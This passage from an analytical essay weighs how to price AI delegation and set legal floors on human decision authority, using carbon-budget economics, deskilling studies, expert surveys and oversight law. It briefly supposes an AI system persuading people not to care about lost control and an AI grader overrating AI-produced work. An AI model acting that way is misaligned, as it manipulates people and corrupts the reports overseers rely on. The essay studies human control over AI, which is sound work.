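If each regretted action cost the user £100, an invented figure, these rates would imply an expected harm of about 2p per conversation. That would be a price for bad advice, which an appraisal should count separately from the loss of collective control. Someone who sends a regrettable message to a former partner is worse off, but society has lost no power over its institutions. A benefits office could also replace all its caseworkers with an AI system that treats every claimant well. No claimant would suffer, but the office would no longer depend on staff who could refuse an unjust order. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment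 could occur with or without much harm of the kind they measured. Adding up individual harms could therefore give a figure far above or far below the collective harm.

### Skill loss after automation

People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it, which would make the delegation hard to reverse. Two studies of colonoscopy tested for this loss of skill by measuring how well doctors found growths in the bowel without AI after a period of using it.

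*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of the first study, which took place at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted procedures in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

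Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors' use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After they lost it, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

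The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate ranges from an 11 per cent fall to a 47 per cent fall. A fall of 11 to 24 per cent would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

An analyst can learn little about control from either study. The AI marked suspicious spots on a screen while the doctor kept examining the patient, so the doctor had help but did not delegate the examination. Doctors who hand over the whole examination might lose more skill. Some lost skills also do not matter for control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The skills that matter are the ones people need to notice and reverse a bad decision.

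### Expert estimates of losing control

Analysts have no past cases to count, so they might turn to experts. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. One of the 24 risks was a loss of human agency and autonomy, defined partly as people delegating key decisions to AI systems. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

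An analyst cannot treat that 5 per cent as the chance of a lasting loss of control, because a $100 billion loss would have met the same threshold. The experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

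An earlier survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts asked for the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put it at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objected to how the survey framed such questions. The answers also don't separate extinction from disempowerment, or sudden takeovers from gradual ones.

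Nordhaus argued that the risk of a climate catastrophe affects the carbon price only if one more unit of emissions changes that risk. The price of a delegated decision likewise depends on how much that decision adds to the risk of losing control. These surveys give only the total risk, so even a reliable figure would not be enough. An analyst could divide the total by the number of decisions, but only with some bold assumptions. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of lasting loss of control, and a trillion delegated decisions account for all of it. Each billion decisions then adds 0.005 percentage points, and the price of one decision runs from 50p to £50, depending on how the analyst values the loss. With 100 billion decisions instead of a trillion, it would run from £5 to £500. These prices reflect the average effect of a decision, and the next decision's effect could be far from that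 average if the risk has a threshold.

### When the loss changes the people who value it

Climate economists can reasonably assume that a family in 2100 will dislike a flood as much as a family does today, but people who lose control over decisions may stop minding. Children who grow up with AI judges, for example, might not see why anyone would want a human one. If people today would pay £1,000 a year to keep control and their grandchildren would pay only £50, the estimated damage is 20 times as large on today's values as on theirs.

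Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this among Claude's users, who gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, because many of those users had noticed and regretted it. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to harm that people cannot see. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and some users may like to defer.

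*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring one person's loss against that person's original goals. In simplified notation, the index is

*Dis* = *V*₀(alone) − E[*V*₀(advised)].

The first term is how well the person could have done without the AI adviser, and the second is how well they can expect to do under its influence. The subscript means that both are measured by the person's original goals. The paper leaves changes in those goals to future work.

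An analyst could likewise value lost authority by what people want now. The measured harm then wouldn't shrink just because people got used to the loss, but today's preferences would permanently override later ones. People once valued many kinds of authority that their descendants were glad to lose, such as a father's legal power over his adult children. Using future preferences has a worse flaw, because an AI system could lower the measured harm by persuading people not to care. Current preferences seem the better starting point for a decision that people make now. The analyst should still publish the estimate based on future preferences too, because the gap between the two reflects a moral disagreement that better forecasting wouldn't resolve.

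### A permanent loss and the discount rate

If the loss never ends, the price depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose losing control costs the world £1 trillion a year, another invented figure, starting next year. With economic growth of 2 per cent, the formula used for carbon, *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, gives the following present values.

| *δ* (%) | *η* | Discount rate (%) | Loss lasting ten years (£ trillion) | Permanent loss, same each year (£ trillion) | Permanent loss, growing with income (£ trillion) |
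|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7.7 | 20 | 33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8.5 | 33 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 48 | 1,000 |

The choice of discount rate hardly affects the value of a ten-year loss, but it changes the value thirtyfold if the loss is permanent and grows with income. A permanent loss of *L* a year is worth *L*/*r* if it stays constant and *L*/(*r* − *g*) if it grows with income. When *η* is 1, *r* − *g* equals *δ*, the discount rate on future welfare, so for a given *L* the value depends only on *δ* and rises without limit as *δ* approaches zero. An analyst could raise the estimate from £20 trillion to £1,000 trillion, which covers most of the range in the invented price, without changing any assumption about AI.

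The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the loss is permanent. If people had a 2 per cent chance in each later year of regaining control for good, the £1,000 trillion in the last row would fall to about £47 trillion. Nobody can show that a loss of control would last forever, or that people would have even a 2 per cent chance each year of ending it. Evidence on whether organisations can take decisions back would therefore help estimate the value of the loss as well as its probability.

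### Whether a rough price beats zero

The best reply to these difficulties is that an appraisal that omits the loss of control in effect values it at zero. An analyst might do better to use the lowest figure in the range, 10p, as carbon modellers who could not give a central figure still offered a lower benchmark.

A little algebra shows when this would help. Suppose the true harm is *v* per decision and officials use a price *p*, so they delegate only decisions that save more than *p*. If each extra penny on the price prevents the same number of delegations, the total loss from wrong choices is proportional to (*p* − *v*)². With no price, it is proportional to *v*². A positive price therefore does better than zero as long as

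*p* < 2*v*.

A price is better than no price only if the true harm is more than half the price, which means more than 5p for a price of 10p and more than £5 for a price of £10. If the true harm is £1, a price of £10 causes 81 times as much loss as no price, which favours starting low. But if the true harm is £10, a price of 10p removes only 2 per cent of the loss, and officials might wrongly believe they had dealt with the problem.

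The reply also assumes that the harm is greater than zero. In any domain where delegation increases people's effective control, a positive price is worse than no price.

The price would also settle few decisions, because the estimates range from 10p to £1,000. The hospital that saves £4 a case by replacing its panel of nurses should go ahead if the price is 10p but not if it is £10. The decision is the same across the whole range only when the saving is below 10p or above £1,000. Even the 10p figure comes from invented inputs. To defend it as a minimum with the loss valued at £10 trillion, an analyst would need evidence that a billion more delegated decisions raise the chance of a lasting loss of control by at least 0.001 percentage points. None of the studies of conversations, colonoscopies or expert opinion measures that effect.

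## Setting a floor on human decision authority

A target-based price for delegation would avoid guesses about damage, but someone has to set the target, which here is a floor on human decision authority. Setting it means choosing a domain, a unit to count, a baseline, a level and a margin for error, and deciding who has the right to make those choices.

### Domain, unit and baseline

A hypothetical benefits office decides 200,000 claims a year, and an AI system could decide nearly all of them. A floor on human decisions could cover this office, all benefits offices or the whole government. A floor over a wider domain is cheaper to meet, because people can keep whichever decisions cost least to keep. But a government with a single floor for courts, tax offices and benefits offices could meet it with tax clerks alone and leave no judge in any court. One workable rule is to group decisions into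 one domain when the people who make them could replace one another. If a caseworker who handles housing claims could learn to decide disability claims in a few weeks, both kinds of claim belong in one domain, and criminal trials belong in another.

A floor can become absurd if it counts the wrong unit. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If a floor required one human decision for every ten of these, people would have to make 100 million decisions a month. That would take almost 48,000 people making 100 each working day. Many of the agents' decisions must have been small steps within a task. A floor should therefore count outcomes,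 such as a claim granted or refused, and count them as human only when a person had real power to decide otherwise.

Officials must also choose whether to set the floor as a number of decisions or as a share of the total. Suppose people decide 20,000 of the office's 200,000 claims, or 10 per cent. AI then makes decisions so cheap that the government reassesses every claimant each quarter, and the total rises to 800,000. If people still decide 20,000, their share falls to 2.5 per cent. A minimum number would keep their skills as well practised as before, but officials would need to set a minimum share to stop people losing influence over what the office does.

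The baseline is the number of claims that people would decide if there were no floor. It determines how much difference the floor will make, but not where the floor should be. Suppose the office expects its staff to decide only 4,000 claims a year by 2030. Officials would have to say whether that forecast includes AI contracts that ministers have approved but that haven't yet started, just as the British government had to choose which climate policies to leave out of its emissions baseline.

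Such forecasts could go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's AI research and development, the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Few domains are likely to change that fast, but a forecast meant to last five years, like those behind carbon budgets, could fail within the first year.

### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists have long had to set limits on losses that are permanent and hard to value. In the 1950s Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at the University of California, proposed a safe minimum standard, under which society should keep a renewable resource, such as a species or a fertile soil, out of the "critical zone" where depletion becomes irreversible. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, present the idea as a challenge from critics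 who thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis was not cautious enough about the distant future.

*Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) gave the rule its best-known form, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. Bishop had worked out the reasoning in an earlier paper, *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977). Extinction is irreversible, and nobody can predict which species will turn out to matter. For example, some American states once paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later used to detect bacterial toxins. The 1977 paper concluded that economists should admit this uncertainty openly instead of looking for a present value to justify saving each species.

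Bishop's main example was the California condor, a vulture of which about 50 were left. Its last major nesting area also looked promising for oil, and he estimated that leaving the oil and other resources alone would cost about $3 million a year at most. He noted that this was about 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, and left society to judge whether it was too much, without estimating what the condor was worth.

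To apply the standard to the benefits office, officials would look for the point at which people could no longer take decisions back within a useful time. Suppose 50 experienced caseworkers could train a full staff in two years, but a smaller group could not. Suppose also that each caseworker has to decide 200 claims a year to stay competent. The floor is then

*F* = *K*ₘᵢₙ × *m* = 50 × 200 = 10,000 claims a year,

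where *K*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest group that could rebuild the service and *m* is the practice each person needs. This is 5 per cent of all claims. If a human decision costs £30 more than a machine's, the floor costs £300,000 a year, and ministers have to judge whether that is acceptable.

The theory behind the standard is weaker than the standard itself. Ciriacy-Wantrup drew on game theory's minimax rule, which is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Bishop noted that this rule is extremely cautious. Under it, if extinction could cost at most $300 million, society should pay $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. The rule also assumes that people know the worst possible loss, but they often don't even know what kinds of loss to expect. Bishop preferred a comparison with insurance. People insure their houses when the premium is small, and live with the risk when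 they can't afford the premium.

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, then showed that the minimax rule does not even reliably favour conservation. They found two equally plausible games, one in which the rule favours saving the species and another in which it favours letting it die out. In an invented example of how this can happen, saving a plant costs £3 million, and a disease it might cure would cost £300 million.

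| What is uncertain | Choice | Loss if things go well (£ million) | Loss if things go badly (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease will strike (the plant certainly cures it) | Save the plant | 3 | 3 |
| | Lose the plant | 0 | 300 |
| Whether the plant cures the disease (which will certainly strike) | Save the plant | 3 | 303 |
| | Lose the plant | 300 | 300 |

In the first game, saving the plant limits the worst loss to £3 million. In the second, the worst outcome is paying to save the plant and suffering the disease anyway, so the minimax rule favours not saving it. Human authority could fit either game. It fits the first if an AI system might fail but caseworkers could certainly correct it. It fits the second if the system will certainly fail but caseworkers might not be able to correct it, and the minimax rule would then favour not paying to keep them.

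The value of waiting is a better argument for a floor. Bishop describes quasi-option value, the extra value of avoiding an irreversible step when better information is on its way. Suppose officials will know in five years whether the office's AI system is sound. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is not, in which case it would do £30 million of harm if nobody could reverse its decisions. Keeping the floor for five years costs £1.5 million and avoids an expected loss of £3 million. If the system proves sound, the office can then lower the floor.

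This argument relies on an estimate of harm, which the target-based method was meant to avoid, but the estimate can be rough. At the same odds, any harm above £15 million would justify the floor, whereas a damage-based price changes whenever the estimate does.

### The margin and who sets it

The floor of 10,000 claims is the product of two guesses, so errors in them multiply. If the office needs 80 caseworkers, and each needs 300 claims a year to stay competent, the floor should be 24,000, or 12 per cent of all claims instead of 5.

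Officials also need a margin for delay. If they count human decisions once a year and the number is falling by 5,000 a year, it could already be 5,000 below the floor when they notice. They would have to act when the count reached 29,000 to be sure of keeping it above 24,000.

An unnecessarily high floor wastes money until officials lower it, while a floor that is too low may allow a permanent loss, so officials should err towards a higher floor. It is hard to say how far, because thresholds are easy to misjudge. Bishop thought the condor might already have passed the point of no return. The population fell further, and in 1987 biologists caught the last wild bird, leaving 27 condors, all in captivity. Captive breeding has since raised the number to several hundred. The species could recover from a far lower level than a cautious economist would have accepted, but only through decades of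 expensive work.

Bishop argued that economists can't say what cost is too high for protecting a species, because the choice divides gains and risks between present and future generations. He called it "inherently a social decision". The Department of Energy and Climate Change likewise accepted that emissions targets combine evidence with political judgement.

A floor on human authority could follow the same pattern, with an independent committee estimating the point of irreversible loss and a legislature choosing the level. The benefits office should not choose it, because the office saves £30 on every claim it delegates. Delegation could also weaken the legislature's control of the floor, because legislators who come to rely on AI systems to tell them how much human authority is enough may lose the ability to judge the answer. Decisions about floors would therefore need their own strong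 protection from delegation.

### Adding and exchanging decisions

A carbon budget works partly because we can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide whatever their source. But decisions differ so much in their effects that a simple count of them means little.

Weights might solve this problem. Carbon accounts already use them to add different gases together, as when the British government counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These weights come from physics, but they also depend on how far ahead people choose to look. On the IPCC's 2021 figures, methane has a little under 30 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century and about 80 times over 20 years. An official could similarly weight each decision by how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. The "Irreversibility Budget" for military AI agents already scores single actions in this way. Scientists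 can measure how much heat each gas traps, but no comparable measurement shows whether a parole ruling deserves 500 times the weight of a parking fine or 5,000 times.

Within one domain, assigning decisions to people at random removes the need for weights. If the benefits office may choose which 10,000 claims its staff decide, it will probably choose the simplest ones, and its caseworkers will lose the ability to handle hard ones. Random assignment would give them a fair sample of easy and hard claims, so counting the claims would be enough. It would also cost more, because the office could no longer give staff only the claims that are cheapest for them to decide.

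Delegated decisions also interact in ways that tonnes of emissions do not. If ten ministries each use a different AI system, a fault in one system affects one ministry, but if they all use the same system, the fault affects all ten, even though the number of delegated decisions is the same. Assigning claims at random does not reduce this risk, so a floor might need a separate rule on how much of government can depend on one supplier.

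A carbon budget can produce a single price because a tonne cut in Leeds makes up for a tonne emitted in Cardiff. Whether human decisions can be exchanged between places in the same way depends on what the floor is for. Suppose a national benefits service keeps 10,000 human decisions a year, all in Leeds. This arrangement works, and may be the cheapest, if the floor is meant to ensure that the country has enough people who could take over from the AI system. But if every claimant is supposed to be able to have a person decide their case, it fails everyone in Cardiff. Only the first kind of floor allows the exchanges needed for a single price.

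### Cumulative emissions and warming

The scientific carbon budget is based on the fact that the planet warms almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the warming at about 0.45°C for each trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

Warming rises nearly in a straight line with cumulative emissions, even though it depends on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. As emissions build up, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean takes up heat more slowly. Together, these effects roughly offset the smaller warming from each further rise in concentration.

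This line lets scientists convert a temperature limit into a number of tonnes. They subtract the warming so far and the warming they expect from other gases, then divide what is left by the warming per tonne. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in November 2025 that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate, and it would add less than 0.08°C.

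The figure is uncertain. In June 2025 Piers Forster and colleagues put the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year, which would leave only about 90 billion for 2026 onwards. With so little left, small errors in measuring past warming change the estimate a lot. But scientists agree on the shape of the relationship between total emissions and warming, so every tonne uses up some of the budget, no matter who emits it or when.

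Nobody has identified such a line for delegation, and researchers do not even agree that handing over more work always reduces control. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split over using AI in AI research. Some observers expect it to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, an organisation could delegate a large share of its work with little loss of control. If control has a threshold, delegating more might have little effect until the loss became severe.

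Officials can set a floor by studying narrow relationships, such as how many cases a caseworker needs to handle to stay competent. This floor would protect people's ability to take decisions back, but it would not show how much control they have at any given level of delegation. Officials still can't start from an acceptable loss of control and calculate how many decisions people may delegate.

### What Anthropic's index measures

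Countries compile inventories of their emissions using common methods, and outside experts review the results from richer countries. Scientists can also check the world total against the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. No government keeps a similar inventory of who makes decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects is struggling to keep up with the technology.

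The index behind the 26 per cent figure is the closest thing to an inventory. It is one of three sets of measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic graded its work from internal records, including Slack messages, and found over 90 per cent of it at AL3 or above and none of the measured work at AL5.

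The index covers one kind of work at one company, and it measures who does the work, not who has authority over it. Suppose Claude leads a quarter of the tasks on each of two teams. Supervisors on the first team reject a tenth of the results and change the direction of the research each month, while those on the second approve everything. The index would be the same for both, although people have much more authority on the first team.

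A rising AI share also does not necessarily mean that people are doing less. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 tasks in February, with AI leading 10 of them, and 2,000 in August, with AI leading 520. AI's share has risen from 1 to 26 per cent, but the number of tasks led by people has also risen, from 990 to 1,480.

The method has other weaknesses. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic accepts that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the grading model overrates the contribution of systems like itself, the 26 per cent figure is too high. Independent records could provide a check. In a separate study, Anthropic had a model classify coding sessions and compared the results with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled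 as creating or modifying code. A benefits office could likewise compare its reported human decisions with logs of how long caseworkers had each file open.

Outside inspection is possible too, but it has limits. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to study how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. It was not testing the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and one person's gain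 in speed doesn't carry over to the whole company. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and more finely graded answers in its internal surveys.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also found that an earlier public risk report by the company "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator enforcing a floor would face the same conflict. Records of how a firm divides decisions between people and AI may also show its rivals how to work faster, whereas an emissions inventory reveals much less about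 how a firm competes.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these from inside the company. That would make its figures more trustworthy, but they would still cover only one firm. Setting a floor requires figures from every organisation in its domain, on a common scale.

### A yearly cap or a shrinking stock

Even with perfect measurements, a floor would have a different structure from a scientific carbon budget. If *eₜ* is the world's emissions in year *t* and *B* is the remaining budget, the limit is

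*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + … ≤ *B*.

The world can emit more in one year if it emits less in another. If *hₜ* is the number of decisions people make in year *t* and *F* is the floor, the rule is

*hₜ* ≥ *F* in every year.

With a floor of 10,000 claims a year, the benefits office can't have people decide 5,000 this year and make up for it with 15,000 next year. If people decided only 5,000 and the AI system failed this year, the office might have too few capable staff to take over.

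How strict this rule needs to be depends on whether the office can reverse delegation. If it can rehire experienced caseworkers within weeks, perhaps because other offices employ plenty of them, a bad year does no lasting damage. The floor then resembles a yearly cap on emissions, and officials can raise or lower it each year as they learn more.

If skills fade, the floor protects a stock that can run down, and the surplus above the floor gets used up much as a carbon budget does. Suppose the office needs 50 competent caseworkers and starts with 100, but delegates every claim and loses a tenth of its remaining competent staff each year. It has 53 after six years and 48 after seven. For the first six years, an inspector who counted competent staff would find no breach, even though people were deciding no claims.

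The comparison with a carbon budget no longer holds after that. Once emissions reach net zero, warming roughly stops, and staying within the budget only requires emissions to stay there. The office, however, would have to replace about five caseworkers a year for as long as it wanted to keep 50. Timing also matters more for skills. A tonne emitted in 2026 adds about as much to long-run warming as one emitted in 2036. But if skill fades by a tenth each year, practice from ten years ago is worth only about 35 per cent as much as practice today, so the office can't maintain skill by having people make more decisions now and none later.

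The rate of decay in real organisations is largely unknown. The colonoscopy studies did not settle it even for doctors whom AI had assisted rather than replaced. Institutions may also lose capacity suddenly. An office that closes its training college or discards its paper records may immediately lose as much capacity as it would have lost over years of staff forgetting their skills. Where officials suspect this kind of loss, they should set the floor on the stock itself, as a minimum number of competent people with working facilities, and derive the yearly number of decisions from it.

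### Minimums in existing law

Several laws already keep some decisions with people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

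This is an individual right, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of human reviews. Suppose a bank makes a million automated loan decisions under the contract exception. If 2 per cent of applicants ask for a person to intervene, its staff must review 20,000 cases. If nobody asks, they need not review any, and the bank could comply with the law even as its staff lost the ability to assess loans.

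Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds if they tell the people affected, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British law therefore relies even more than before on the people affected to challenge decisions.

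Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Neither rule requires people to override a system a certain number of times or to decide a certain share of cases without it.

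Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations can delegate many decisions to AI in that time, so any later floor may have to start from a different baseline.

Other rules reserve a single kind of decision for humans. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, but it amounts to a floor of 100 per cent for that decision. In 2026 California legislated on the firing of workers by AI alone, but a rule about dismissals still leaves an employer free to let AI systems set every shift.

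Reserving a category of decisions for people would meet a required total only by chance. If a law required people to decide every fraud accusation at the invented benefits office, and there were 2,000 accusations a year, it would guarantee only a fifth of the 10,000 human decisions the office needs to stay able to take decisions back. Legislators could reserve more categories to reach 10,000, but the total would still change with the caseload.

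American rules on inherently governmental functions come closer to protecting capacity. A 1998 statute defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them, such as commanding troops and conducting prosecutions. The rules were written to limit contractors, so they do not clearly stop an official from handing the same decisions to software. In a 2011 policy letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy went further and told agencies to keep enough skilled employees to stay in control of work critical to their missions, even if contractors do much of it. This is close to a safe minimum standard, although the letter set no general minimum number of employees.

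One American law sets a numerical limit, though on military maintenance rather than AI. Military departments may spend no more than half of each year's depot maintenance funds on contractors, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver for national security. A related statute requires the military to keep a core repair capability of its own, so that it has the skills and equipment it needs in an emergency. Together they set a floor on the work done by government employees, for much the same reason that a country might want a floor on human decisions. The limit is measured in dollars, so work on ships, aircraft and tanks can be added together. A government could similarly require an agency to spend a minimum share of its budget on human decision-makers, though the agency might then pay people who decided very little.

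## Deriving a delegation price from the floor

Once a legislature has set a floor, analysts can derive a delegation price from it, much as Britain derived its 2009 carbon price from an emissions target. They also need a baseline and a list of ways to keep more decisions with people, with the cost of each.

### An agency with a million decisions

An invented licensing agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. They all have equal weight, so a simple count is enough. The floor requires people to decide at least 400,000 of them. Without a floor, managers expect people to decide 250,000, which is the baseline. The gap is

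*G* = 400,000 − 250,000 = 150,000 decisions.

The agency has four ways to fill it.

| Way to keep decisions with people | Decisions available | Retention cost (£ per decision) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm or reject the AI system's recommendations | 60,000 | 2 | 60,000 |
| Staff decide routine renewals | 50,000 | 6 | 110,000 |
| Staff decide new applications | 70,000 | 15 | 180,000 |
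| Staff interview applicants and decide disputed cases | 100,000 | 40 | 280,000 |

The cheapest plan uses all of the first two options and 40,000 of the new applications. It costs

60,000 × £2 + 50,000 × £6 + 40,000 × £15 = £1,020,000 a year.

The delegation price is £15, the retention cost of the last decision needed to meet the floor. The average retention cost, £6.80, would be the wrong figure for an appraisal, because if the agency hands one more decision to the AI system and still has to meet the floor, its staff must keep one more new application, at a cost of £15.

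### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Gap | Delegation price (£) | Least total cost (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 15 | 1,020,000 |
| Floor of 350,000 | 100,000 | 6 | 360,000 |
| Baseline of 150,000 | 250,000 | 40 | 4,270,000 |
| No £2 option | 150,000 | 40 | 2,550,000 |

The price moves in jumps because the agency has only four options. It stays at £15 for any floor between 360,000 and 430,000, so legislators' disagreements within that range wouldn't affect it. A real agency would probably have dozens of options, so its price would change in smaller steps.

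The £2 option might disappear if inspectors found that its reviewers had 20 seconds for each case and never rejected a recommendation. Those reviewers would have no real authority, so their 60,000 decisions would not count towards the floor, and the agency would have to keep some disputed cases at £40 each. The price depends on how many of the 60,000 are genuine. If 30,000 are, the first three options together provide exactly 150,000 decisions, so the agency needs disputed cases only if fewer than 30,000 are genuine.

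A mistake about the cost of the cheapest option matters much less. If each review costs £4 instead of £2, the total rises by £120,000 but the price is still £15. Analysts should therefore check whether the cheap options involve real authority before refining their costs. In 2009, doubts about a few cheap savings from better driving similarly raised British officials' carbon price from £49 to £63.

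If the baseline falls by 100,000, the AI system is taking over 100,000 decisions that managers had expected people to make, and the agency could try to keep those with people too. If that cost £1 each, they would go to the top of the list of options and the price would stay at £15. The price rises to £40 only if keeping them costs at least £40 each, perhaps because the staff who used to make them have left. Analysts therefore have to revise the list whenever they revise the baseline.

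### The cost of control and its value

The £15 is what the agency pays to keep the last decision with a person. No estimate of harm enters the calculation, so the price would be the same however much human authority was worth. If legislators know the price and keep the floor, they show at most that they think the last human decision is worth £15 or more. The invented damage estimates ran from £0.10 to £1,000, a range too wide to confirm or reject that judgement.

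The price also depends on how good the AI system is. For any option, the retention cost is roughly

*k* = (*h* − *a*) + *L*(*e*ₕ − *e*ₐ),

where *h* and *a* are the costs of a human decision and an AI decision, *e*ₕ and *e*ₐ are their error rates, and *L* is the average cost of an error. If a person decides a new application for £20, the AI system does it for £5, and both get 5 per cent of cases wrong, the retention cost is £15. If the AI system's cost falls to £1, the retention cost rises to £19. If its error rate then falls to 3 per cent, and an error costs £200 on average, the retention cost reaches £23.

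If every option became £8 more expensive in this way, the delegation price would rise to £23, even if the harm from losing control had not changed. Managers would also want to delegate more decisions. That would lower the baseline and widen the gap, which could raise the price further.

The Department of Energy and Climate Change expected stricter targets to raise the carbon price over time and better technology to hold it down. Progress in AI, by contrast, raises the delegation price because it makes each retained decision relatively more expensive and increases the number that the agency has to retain. AI tools could offset some of this by helping people decide faster, for example by finding the relevant documents in a file. However, a caseworker who reads only the system's summary may have little basis for disagreeing with it.

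The floor will therefore come under the most pressure when delegation is most attractive. Ministers might argue that a floor was reasonable when the price was £15 but isn't at £40. They could be right, especially if the AI system now makes so few mistakes that people rarely need to correct it. To show that, they would need evidence about the harm from losing control, which they cannot get from the price.

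### A zero price until the floor binds

If people already decide more cases than the floor requires, the delegation price is zero. Suppose people at the licensing agency decided 900,000 cases a year five years ago and decide 410,000 now. The AI system has taken over almost half of the agency's decisions, and the price has been zero throughout. If the baseline falls to 390,000 next year, the price will rise to only £2.

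Something similar happened in the European Union's emissions trading scheme during its trial phase, from 2005 to 2007. Governments had no reliable emissions data, so they set the caps from estimates, according to the European Commission. The caps totalled 6,542 million tonnes over the three years, but the UK's National Audit Office (2012) reported emissions of only 6,093 million. The scheme had about 7 per cent more allowances than firms needed.

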